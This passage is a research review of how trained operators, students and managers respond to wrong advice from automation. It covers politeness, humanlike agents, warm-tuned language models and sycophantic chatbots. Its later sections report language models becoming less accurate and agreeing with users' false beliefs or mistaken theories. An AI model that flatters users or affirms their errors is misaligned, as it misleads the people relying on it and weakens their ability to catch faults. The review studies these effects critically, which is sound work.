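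Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than they originally drew. It is reasonable evidence that automating a procedure does not always make trained crews much worse at handling a plant fault. It does not show that crews would resist wrong advice, or that recommending an action is as safe as giving a diagnosis.

Two aviation studies, both in Jamieson and Skraaning's table of six studies of complex work, come closer to answering those questions. One is the aircraft-icing experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues cite. Wrong recommendations harmed the decisions of commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator, consistent with the lumberjack effect. In the other, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave twenty experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when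 it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14). These results suggest that professional experience does not protect people from wrong advice, at least in aviation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also suggest that nobody may be able to measure the degree of automation in a working plant. For an experiment in 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as involving more or less automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long automatic devices had been active, and how often operators had taken over from them by hand. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. A rule such as "keep the degree of automation low" would therefore be hard to apply to a whole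 control room, but a designer can still decide whether an adviser should give a diagnosis, an action or both for a particular fault.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

In this field, transparency usually means letting operators see what automation is doing and why. For example, if a tank leaks, an automatic controller may open the feed valve further to keep the level steady. The level looks normal, and the operator learns of the leak only when the valve can't open any further. A display of the controller's activity would reveal the leak earlier.

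*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of local devices such as controllers, interlocks and programs that switch groups of components on or off. The crews' performance improved, as the researchers had expected. In the third, an automated system took control of the plant and carried out procedures, and the benefits did not appear even though separate displays showed what the system was doing.

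The difference may lie in how operators could use the information. An operator can compare the position of a feed valve with a level or a flow. A display of an automated agent's activity shows which step it has reached, but the operator still has to work out whether that step is right. This explanation is speculative, and the third experiment may have failed for other reasons, such as the crews' unfamiliarity with the system. In a 2009 Halden experiment, which may be the same one, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators had never worked with anything like it.

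That 2009 experiment also produced some evidence against the view that highly automated plants leave operators out of touch. Jamieson and Skraaning describe how experts searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew seemed to be following events. After examining the 17 more closely, the researchers concluded that the loss of performance they had expected had not occurred. However, the operators were there to help when something failed, which gave them more reason to pay attention than someone supervising a reliable adviser through hundreds of uneventful shifts would have.

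*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews tests of an influential model from American military research, under which an automated agent should disclose its goals, its reasoning and the outcome it expects. More disclosure only sometimes improved people's performance, and it had little or no effect on situation awareness. Designers had also applied the model inconsistently, so the studies did not all test the same thing.

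An AI adviser leaves the action to the operator, unlike the agent in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), a more recent experiment, found that additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. Perhaps people use the extra information mainly to judge a recommendation. If so, the recommendation to open a bypass valve might be safer with the flow reading next to it. But a friendly explanation of the same recommendation, with no new reading, would give the operator nothing more to judge it by.

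### Students as substitutes for operators

Many experiments use students because licensed operators are scarce and expensive to recruit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent years testing whether this is acceptable. Its researchers gave students simpler tasks on a simplified control panel, an approach they call "equal but different" because it is intended to make the work as demanding for a student as the full version is for an operator. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three of the experiments and concludes that the mental demands on students and experts were comparable, so students can help identify designs that create too much work.

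Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that the researchers reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43% and chose tasks that follow simple rules, such as checking a reading or noticing a change. A later experiment with former operators found similar responses to workload, with some differences in detail.

This is useful evidence about workload, but it does not show that students and operators would be equally likely to follow wrong advice. The simplified tasks leave out much of the knowledge that operators have and students lack. Students can notice a changed flow reading as well as operators can, but only someone who knows the plant will notice that the flow is too low for that valve position. That knowledge might help an operator catch an adviser's mistake. It might also make the operator overconfident, as when the crew at Three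 Mile Island dismissed a hot drain pipe because it was usually hot.

Watkins and colleagues also ran two experiments on automated emergency procedures, in which participants played the part of reactor operators in a three-person crew. In one condition, the automation waited for the participant's approval before each action. In the other, it went ahead unless the participant intervened, so participants had to stop a wrong action before it happened. The second condition sped up some responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes made participants feel more pressed for time, especially in simpler tasks.

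Trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Participants' prior attitudes made more difference. Those who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload, and their performance varied more. The effect of an adviser's manner might therefore depend on what operators already believe about AI, so an experiment should measure those beliefs before participants see the adviser's first message.

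### Managers using a language model

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model chatbot with a dashboard of charts and tables in an experiment. The 134 participants, recruited online, were managers in manufacturing and related industries. Most had responsibilities in operations or production, but they were not control-room operators. About 12% worked in oil and gas, utilities or mining.

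Each manager used either the chatbot or the dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and retrieved machine signals, alarms and maintenance records from the same data that the dashboard displayed. The three tasks required managers to find and combine progressively more information. The researchers measured accuracy, time and perceived workload, then asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for further decisions.

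The chatbot reduced perceived workload overall and made the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither the chatbot nor the dashboard was consistently more accurate. The chatbot gives one answer at a time, so a manager comparing several machines must remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps the figures visible. Finding the root cause of an upset also means comparing many readings, so the chatbot's advantage may be smallest during upsets, when operators most need help.

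The order of the tasks may also explain why the chatbot had lost its advantage by the third task. Everyone did the easiest task first and the hardest last, because each built on the one before, so dashboard users had time to learn where things were. Figliè and colleagues cite earlier work in which the initial benefits of a conversational interface faded with repeated use. Practice would matter even more for an operator who uses the same screens every day.

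The sample also favoured careful people. Of the 185 who completed the study, the researchers excluded 51, mostly for ignoring instructions or failing attention and comprehension checks. This is sensible in an online experiment, but operators in a real plant are sometimes too tired to read carefully late in a long shift.

Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. This suggests some caution about language models among industrial managers, but it does not show how often they would act on a wrong answer. The researchers measured intended reliance, or what people said they would do, and did not vary whether the chatbot's answers were right. They also did not vary the chatbot's manner, so the experiment provides no evidence about warmth or confident wording.

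### What trained professionals change

A crew can catch mistakes that a single person would miss, but only if its members check separately. Suppose each member has a 43% chance of following a wrong diagnosis, the rate in the first of the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments. If two people checked independently, both would miss the mistake about 18% of the time, and three would all miss it about 8% of the time. If the second and third accepted the first person's judgement, the rate would stay at 43%. An AI adviser could push the rate towards 43%, because everyone would read the same diagnosis before forming an opinion. Working as a crew did not prevent the error at Three Mile Island.

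Procedures also help, because an operator can compare a recommendation with a document that experts reviewed in advance. The protection is weaker if the adviser chooses the procedure. An operator who carefully follows the steps for a stuck cooling valve may not discover that the valve is fine and its position sensor has failed.

Professionals are also susceptible to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nystad, Kaarstad and McDonald, which found that operators under a high workload may misdiagnose a fault by interpreting it within the wrong framework. The risk was greatest when they did not consider several explanations for an abnormal instrument reading. An adviser that presents a single diagnosis early in an upset could lead the operator to adopt the wrong framework before considering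 any other.

All these safeguards could lower the unsafe acceptance rate, and years of experience probably make a difference too. But Jamieson and Skraaning's crews received no wrong recommendations, and Figliè and colleagues asked managers only what they intended to do. Nobody yet knows what the rate would be for a licensed crew with an AI adviser, or whether it would fall within the AutoCAMS range of 5% to 74%.

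## Experiments with polite, rude and humanlike automation

The simulator studies with nuclear crews and the experiment with industrial managers did not vary how the automation treated people. Other researchers, mostly using student participants, have compared patient systems with ones that interrupt, praise with blame, and humanlike agents with plain ones. Politeness improved people's decisions in one well-known experiment and worsened them in another, but much of this apparent conflict disappears when accuracy, rated trust and acceptance of wrong advice are considered separately.

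### Patient and interruptive advice

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller tested 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. Participants flew with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated adviser monitored the engines. When a reading looked abnormal, a text message appeared with the name of that reading, another reading to cross-check and a possible fault, such as a flame-out in one engine. The participant then had to diagnose the fault.

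The adviser was right about either 60% or 80% of malfunctions and delivered its messages in one of two styles. The patient version gave a five-second warning, stayed silent if the participant was already doing what it would have asked, and waited for one query to finish before suggesting another. The interruptive version gave no warning, told people to do things they were already doing, and urged the next query too early. One participant said afterwards, "That really bugged me."

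Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the adviser was more reliable and when it was patient. With a patient adviser that was right 60% of the time, they did almost as well as with an interruptive one that was right 80% of the time. Trust ratings showed the same pattern. Patience seems to have raised trust about as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy did, although it was no indication of whether a particular diagnosis was right.

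It is tempting to conclude that good manners led people to follow bad advice, but the experiment does not show this. Parasuraman and Miller reported one score for each condition, which combined the faults on which the adviser was right with those on which it was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser is right 60% of the time and that people using the interruptive version diagnose 60% of faults correctly whether its advice is right or wrong. Patience then raises the overall score to 70%. Either of these changes would produce that score:

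| | Correct when the advice is right | Correct when the advice is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive adviser | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Patient adviser, people follow it more | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Patient adviser, people check it more | 60% | 85% | 70% |

Patience makes people more vulnerable to the adviser's mistakes in the second row and less vulnerable in the third. Plant managers would want to know which effect had occurred before copying the design.

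Parasuraman and Miller also considered whether any interruption would have the same effect. They gave four more people general reminders to check the engines, with or without a warning. The adviser's reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but the intrusiveness of the reminders did not, and the researchers concluded that rudeness mattered more than interruption. Four people are too few to rule out even a fairly large effect. The reminders were also easy to ignore because they contained no specific request, whereas participants had to read each instruction from the interruptive adviser to discover that it was redundant, which took attention whether or not it felt rude.

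The article's conclusion attributes the best results to advice given in a "polite and friendly manner". The adviser was polite in its timing, but the experiment did not vary how friendly its wording was. The result is a good reason to stop an adviser from interrupting an operator halfway through a check, but it provides very little evidence about whether the adviser should address the operator by first name.

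### Praise and blame

In his Clemson University master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) varied wording instead of timing. He recruited 208 students, who took part on their own computers, and analysed the results of 204. About half played a taxi dispatcher who had ten seconds to find the closest taxi and customer on a map. The others played a military commander who had to match the closest friendly and enemy units. The two tasks differed only in their labels, map background and instructions.

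An automated aid listed the possible pairs and their distances. In half of the trials the list was in random order, and in the other half the aid put what it calculated to be the best pair at the top, in effect recommending it. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Each student completed four blocks of fifty trials, one for each combination of list order and reliability.

The automation's manner differed only in its feedback after each decision. Students in the polite condition read messages such as "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" when they were right, and an apology with encouragement when they were wrong. Those in the rude condition read "correct answer" when they were right, and a rebuke such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" when they were wrong.

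Guyton expected politeness to improve performance. In the taxi task, students who received rude feedback chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those who received polite feedback. In the battlefield task, the rates were almost the same (65.3% and 65.6%). Students reported a higher workload with rude feedback.

One explanation is that blame made students doubt themselves and rely on the aid. With the sorted list, those who received rude feedback said they relied on the aid more (59.8 versus 53 on a scale from 10 to 100). The experiment was published as catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, from the Clemson laboratory behind the thesis. The paper concludes that rudeness can increase automation bias and reliance, and that this improved performance when the aid was most capable, with a sorted list that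 was right 80% of the time.

If that is correct, the higher scores are not reassuring. A student who always chose the better aid's top pair would score 80%, while students with sorted lists averaged about 72%. Relying more on the aid therefore raises scores in this game, even though it also means accepting more of the ten wrong recommendations in each block of fifty.

Other explanations are possible. The rude messages about mistakes were red and had exclamation marks, so they may have been easier to notice. The message for a right answer was two words long in the rude condition and ten in the polite one. Guyton suggests the shorter feedback may have been clearer.

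The statistical tests in the thesis also seem to have treated four blocks from one student as if they came from four different people, which makes it easier to mistake chance differences between students for effects of the feedback. Only 97 of the students analysed did the taxi task, but the test comparing the two kinds of feedback has 377 degrees of freedom, close to the total number of blocks. The main analyses have about 820 degrees of freedom for 204 students. By a rough correction, the taxi result would no longer be statistically significant if the correlation between a student's scores in different blocks were above about 0.3, which would be unsurprising for one person repeating one task. The published claim about automation bias deserves more confidence than the thesis only if the published analysis accounted for which blocks came from the same student.

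### A polite chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, measured acceptance of wrong advice separately from overall accuracy, which neither earlier experiment did. The researchers gave 196 students at Clemson and the West Point military academy a quiz of thirty hard multiple-choice questions. Some students had no help, and 120 used what looked like a chatbot but gave answers the researchers had prepared in advance. It answered 21 questions correctly and nine incorrectly, and each wrong answer matched one of the choices. Half the prepared answers had a neutral tone, and the other half made the same claims with polite phrases such as "with respect".

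The paper reports that students chose the chatbot's false answer in 25% of trials when it was neutral and in 20% when it was polite. These figures appear to be shares of all thirty questions. If they were shares of the nine questions on which the chatbot was wrong, the polite group could have scored at most 67% on the quiz, and it scored 69%. Dividing by nine instead gives the following rates:

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Quiz score |
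|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 69% |

On this reading, politeness lowered the unsafe acceptance rate by about 17 percentage points and hardly affected how often people accepted correct answers. Pak and colleagues call the effect modest, but it would be a large improvement in a control room. The effect is also the opposite of what the halo effect predicts.

The high rates in both groups are easier to understand given that students without the chatbot scored 39%. The chatbot was right 70% of the time and students had no way to check it, so they would have scored 70% by accepting every answer, slightly more than either group did. Students who rejected a false answer often did not know the correct one. An operator who rejects a false diagnosis may not know the correct one either, but can still avoid opening the wrong valve.

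The polite answers may have differed in more than tone. In the example Pak and colleagues print, the false answer credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian immigrant. The polite rewrite adds "with respect" and ends by suggesting that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which comes close to telling the reader to check. False answers were also about ten words longer on average in the polite version, and students who received the polite answers found the quiz more mentally demanding. Perhaps the odd sentences made them read more carefully. If so, the benefit would fade as the phrasing became familiar.

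### Why the results differ

Parasuraman and Miller's patient adviser left its users more attention for a difficult combination of tasks. Guyton's feedback arrived after the decision, so it could not interrupt anything. He gave students a second task to keep them busy, clicking a button when a certain name appeared. They caught only about 10% of the names on average, so most of them were in effect doing one task.

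Rude advice might also make someone think less of the adviser, while rude feedback on their own performance might make them think less of themselves. Students rated how well they could manage without the aid at an average of 66.7 after polite feedback and 62.8 after rude feedback. Guyton counts this as greater trust in the polite automation, but the question measures self-confidence, and a self-confident person has less reason to rely on an aid.

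People seem to have relied less on the politer system in both later experiments, so the two agree more than their accuracy scores suggest. Relying on it less lowered scores slightly where the aid was worth following and made little difference in the quiz. These results would conflict with the 2004 experiment only if its participants did better by following the patient adviser more, and nobody knows whether they did. The size of the 2004 effect is also very uncertain because the experiment had only 16 participants. When the true effect is small, a significant result from a sample that size usually overestimates it.

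The baselines differ as well. Guyton compared polite with rude feedback, while Pak and colleagues compared polite with neutral answers. Plant managers choosing between a friendly adviser and a plain one need the comparison with neutral answers. The phrase "with respect" is also formal courtesy, which is different from the greetings and encouragement of a warm adviser.

Guyton's praise is closer to that kind of warmth, and it may have made students rely on themselves more. An adviser that compliments operators should not be expected to have the same effect, because the program in the experiment had the right answers and praised students only when they found them. An adviser in a control room cannot detect when it is wrong, so it might praise operators for agreeing with it, which could teach them to accept its recommendations.

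### Humanlike faces and voices

An adviser can also seem friendly because it has a face, a voice or a name. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike, especially when people were more uncertain. The researchers call this trust resilience, but trust ought to fall when advice gets worse. An adviser fed by a drifting sensor would also become gradually less reliable, and a humanlike face might make an operator slower to notice.

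Trust depended on the agents' behaviour as well as their appearance. The differences between the agents largely disappeared when they used humanlike ways of repairing trust. A text-only adviser that makes a good apology after a mistake might therefore keep as much unearned trust as one with a face.

Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research found that people may like a humanlike agent more but obey it less. According to Georgia Tech, participants in one experiment answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In a second experiment, on moral choices such as what to do about an undercharged restaurant bill, participants preferred a humanlike voice but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, since people tend to see machines as more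 objective than humans. In a driving simulation, however, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

If a robotic manner increases compliance, it should also increase compliance with wrong advice, unless people can tell when the advice is wrong. The university's article recommends robotic agents where safety depends on obedience. That makes sense for a fire alarm, but obeying an adviser that is sometimes wrong is hazardous, so a voice that makes operators slightly less compliant could be safer.

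*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis with two experiments, tested the effect of false information more directly. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained errors and that they believed a robot had prepared. The robot looked human, mechanical or something in between, but its appearance did not change how far the errors misled participants, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to how much they trusted the robot. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians with a robot's advice. People trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, and whether the robot was physically present or on a screen had no effect.

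Some of these null results may come from weak manipulations. *the mind in the machine* criticises earlier experiments for changing a robot's appearance without measuring whether people then credited it with a more humanlike mind. If they did not, the experiment tested only a change in appearance, not the idea that humanlike machines inspire trust. Even so, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on videos of agents, found that people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on how human it looks or acts.

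### Rated trust and actual decisions

Several of these experiments recorded both what people said about the automation and what they did with it. The two often disagree:

| Experiment | Ratings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* | More trust in the patient adviser | More correct diagnoses with the patient adviser |
| Guyton | No difference in total trust | More correct choices after rude feedback, in the taxi task only |
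| Pak and colleagues | No significant difference in trust | Fewer wrong answers accepted from the polite chatbot |
| Georgia Tech | Humanlike agents rated better | Humanlike agents followed less in the trivia and moral-choice experiments |

Only the chatbot experiment reports separately how often people accepted wrong advice, and its trust ratings did not show the effect. A plant that compared two versions of an adviser with a trust questionnaire would have found them equivalent, although operators might accept far more wrong advice from one of them.

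Trust ratings can also fail to follow the automation's accuracy. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid's reliability changed from block to block, and people received immediate feedback on their own answers. Their scores rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. Politeness does not always raise trust ratings either. *Understandable Robots* (2022) compared polite and plain robots, some of which made mistakes. Mistakes sharply reduced trust, while politeness made no significant difference to trust in a robot that performed correctly. About two-thirds of the participants least liked the polite robot that made mistakes.

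People can answer carefully and still show a gap between their ratings and their decisions, because a rating usually sums up a whole session, while a decision concerns one piece of advice and depends on the alternatives. Someone with little faith in the chatbot still had good reason to follow it on a question they knew nothing about, and an operator who knows the cooling system well can overrule an adviser they generally trust.

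Recording what people check comes closer to measuring the behaviour that matters. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a health-information task with one of two AI search personas, and measured their use of the cited sources separately from their reliance and trust. The persona showed some promise as a way to change how often people used the sources, and the effect depended partly on how well they understood health information. But the personas differed in both warmth and formality, so a designer could not tell from the result which to change.

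## Experiments with warm language models

In most experiments on politeness and humanlike agents, the researchers fixed the advice in advance, so its manner could not affect its accuracy. A language model composes its own answers, and training it to sound friendly can make more of them wrong. Researchers have measured this increase in errors by testing the models themselves. In experiments on users, a friendly tone has had smaller and less consistent effects, but a chatbot's agreement with people's mistakes has had a large effect.

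### Retraining five models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and one model each from the Mistral and Qwen families. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 responses in a warmer style. They then trained each model further on the rewritten responses so that it would produce similar text, a process called fine-tuning.

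The rewriting instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we". It had to keep every fact the same and could not use emojis or add greetings of its own.

The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medical questions and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers compared a sample of its grades with grades given by people. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

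In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. That range seems to describe the larger increases, because the average on plain questions was 7.4 points. Errors rose by 8.6 points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average relative increase was 60%, as when an error rate rises from 5% to 8%.

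Some of the wrong answers were evasive as well as friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

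### False beliefs and expressed emotion

Users often reveal what they think or feel when they ask a question. The researchers therefore repeated the questions with additions such as a remark about feeling down, a wrong answer that the user believed, or both. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
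|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much depends on the answer | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points, so a false belief added about four points. An operator who never suggested a diagnosis would avoid these extra errors but would still face the others.

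Operators have little reason to tell an adviser that they are sad. They are more likely to mention that a reactor is about to shut down, but statements about the stakes did not widen the gap. Anger made no significant difference either. The results for false beliefs matter more in a control room, because an operator may well have a theory before asking for help.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on responses rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

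This comparison also helps address the possibility that GPT-4o altered some facts while making the responses warmer. The researchers checked only 50 of those responses, but the 2025 version describes the cold responses as the warm ones with the warmth removed. If so, any altered facts would probably have remained in the cold responses, yet the cold models did not become less accurate.

The warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A plant that relied on a supplier's scores on such tests could therefore miss the problem.

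A company that wanted a friendly adviser would probably write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, rather than retrain the model. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models a prompt asking for warmth, accuracy tended to fall, but by less than after retraining and less consistently across models and tasks. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users expressed false beliefs. The prompt asked the model to behave like a close friend, so the results may exaggerate the risk from an adviser that is only polite.

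The size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Later experiments with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, described below, tested how people respond to a chatbot and did not repeat the warmth training. An adviser that only puts another program's diagnosis into words, like the one at Argonne, would also have fewer chances to make mistakes than a model answering medical questions from memory.

### The same arguments in a friendlier tone

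To test the effect of tone on people, researchers have to keep the content the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did this with 407 people in the United Kingdom and an assistant based on GPT-5.4. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants gave their decision and rating again.

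All participants received the same counterarguments, but the assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and its explanations were either tailored or untailored. The warm assistant praised each question ("Great question") and used emojis. The tailored explanations used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (95% interval) | Approved at first, then rejected |
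|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 (6.7 to 16.3) | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 (−0.2 to 9.0) | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 (3.5 to 12.9) | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Compared with that assistant, and after adjustment for differences between participants, confidence fell 7.7 points less with the warm, untailored assistant (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3) and 7.6 points less with the neutral, tailored one (1.0 to 14.2). It fell 3.6 points less with the warm, tailored assistant, but this difference was not clear (interval from 10.2 points less to 3.0 points more).

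Averaged over tailored and untailored explanations, warmth made the assistant 1.9 points less persuasive, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.5 to an increase of 2.8. This result does not show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they did not test either possibility.

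Reliance did not differ detectably between the four groups. In the researchers' model, the standardised direct effect of warmth on the final decision was −0.04, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.12. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% in both the warm and neutral groups then rejected it. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives an interval of about ±11 percentage points for the difference. The experiment makes a very large effect of tone unlikely, but it cannot rule out a ten-point rise in the unsafe acceptance rate, which would matter a great deal in a plant.

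These decisions also cannot show overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. Participants may have changed their minds because they thought the counterarguments were good. The experiment measured deference to the assistant, which is hard to separate from an order effect because the assistant always spoke after the experts. Participants also rated the neutral assistants' warmth at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, so they did not see these assistants as cold.

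### When the chatbot is wrong half the time

An earlier experiment by the same researchers did include wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered further help. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

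People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (*p* = 0.030). Warmth about doubled the odds of agreement (an effect of 0.72 on the log-odds scale). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of accepting a warm chatbot's, with a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 80%.

Warmth raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much (0.66, *p* = 0.057). It seems to have made people more agreeable in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the adviser is usually right, this could even increase the number of correct decisions. It would still be dangerous in a plant where a rare wrong recommendation could cause an explosion.

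The participants' own accuracy did not change significantly when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another. Warmth may partly have shifted people from one wrong answer to another.

The analysis controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but they gave that rating after reading the chatbot's answer. Its tone could have affected the rating, so the estimate may not capture the full effect of warmth. The result is reasonable but not strong evidence that warmth increases overreliance.

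Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. That depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. If operators vary in the same way, a group who never check could go unnoticed in an average rate of checking. The result also fits the AutoCAMS finding that people can open the right readings and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

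Politeness had the opposite effect in the experiment by Pak and colleagues, but they tested formal courtesy, which is very different from enthusiasm and emojis. Both results may hold for the wording tested, in which case a result for one friendly style would be a poor guide to another.

### Chatbots that agree with mistakes

Sycophancy can occur without warmth. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied it in a task that resembles fault diagnosis. They gave each of 24 students two machine-learning programs with four planted errors apiece, and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They then used a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that tended to correct them for the other.

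Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not significantly above zero. The difference between the chatbots was 44.5 percentage points, and the reported test implies a 95% interval of about 17 to 72. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

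This experiment is the closest of these to an operator's work, but it does not isolate the effect of agreement on reliance. The sycophantic chatbot was less accurate by design whenever a student had the wrong idea. Students may have done worse because its agreement made them less critical, or because it gave them worse advice. In the terms used earlier, the experiment may have raised both *e* and *a*. The students were also novices, and an experienced operator should start with fewer misconceptions.

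A chatbot can also reinforce a mistake while telling the truth. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind a series of three-number sequences, the first of which was 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their theory, received another sequence that followed the rule, and revised their theory.

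Suppose a participant thinks the rule is even numbers that increase by two, but the real rule allows any three even numbers from 2 to 20, including repeats. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both. The real rule allows 1,000 sequences, and only eight of them increase by two. If the chatbot had chosen at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the participant's theory as under the real rule. A participant who assumes a random choice should therefore become much more confident. But the chatbot chose the sequence to fit the theory, so it is no evidence for that theory over the real rule.

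Among participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100 because the new numbers often contradicted their theories. Among those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points.

Praise does not seem to explain the difference. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, slightly more than with the default chatbot. An adviser in a plant that never compliments the operator could still mention only the readings that support the operator's theory.

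*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is about personal conduct rather than facts. In one of its experiments, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. According to Batista and Griffiths, people trusted the sycophantic models more and became more convinced that they themselves were right. An adviser that approves of an operator's decisions might have a similar effect, but a neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison than one that always disapproves.

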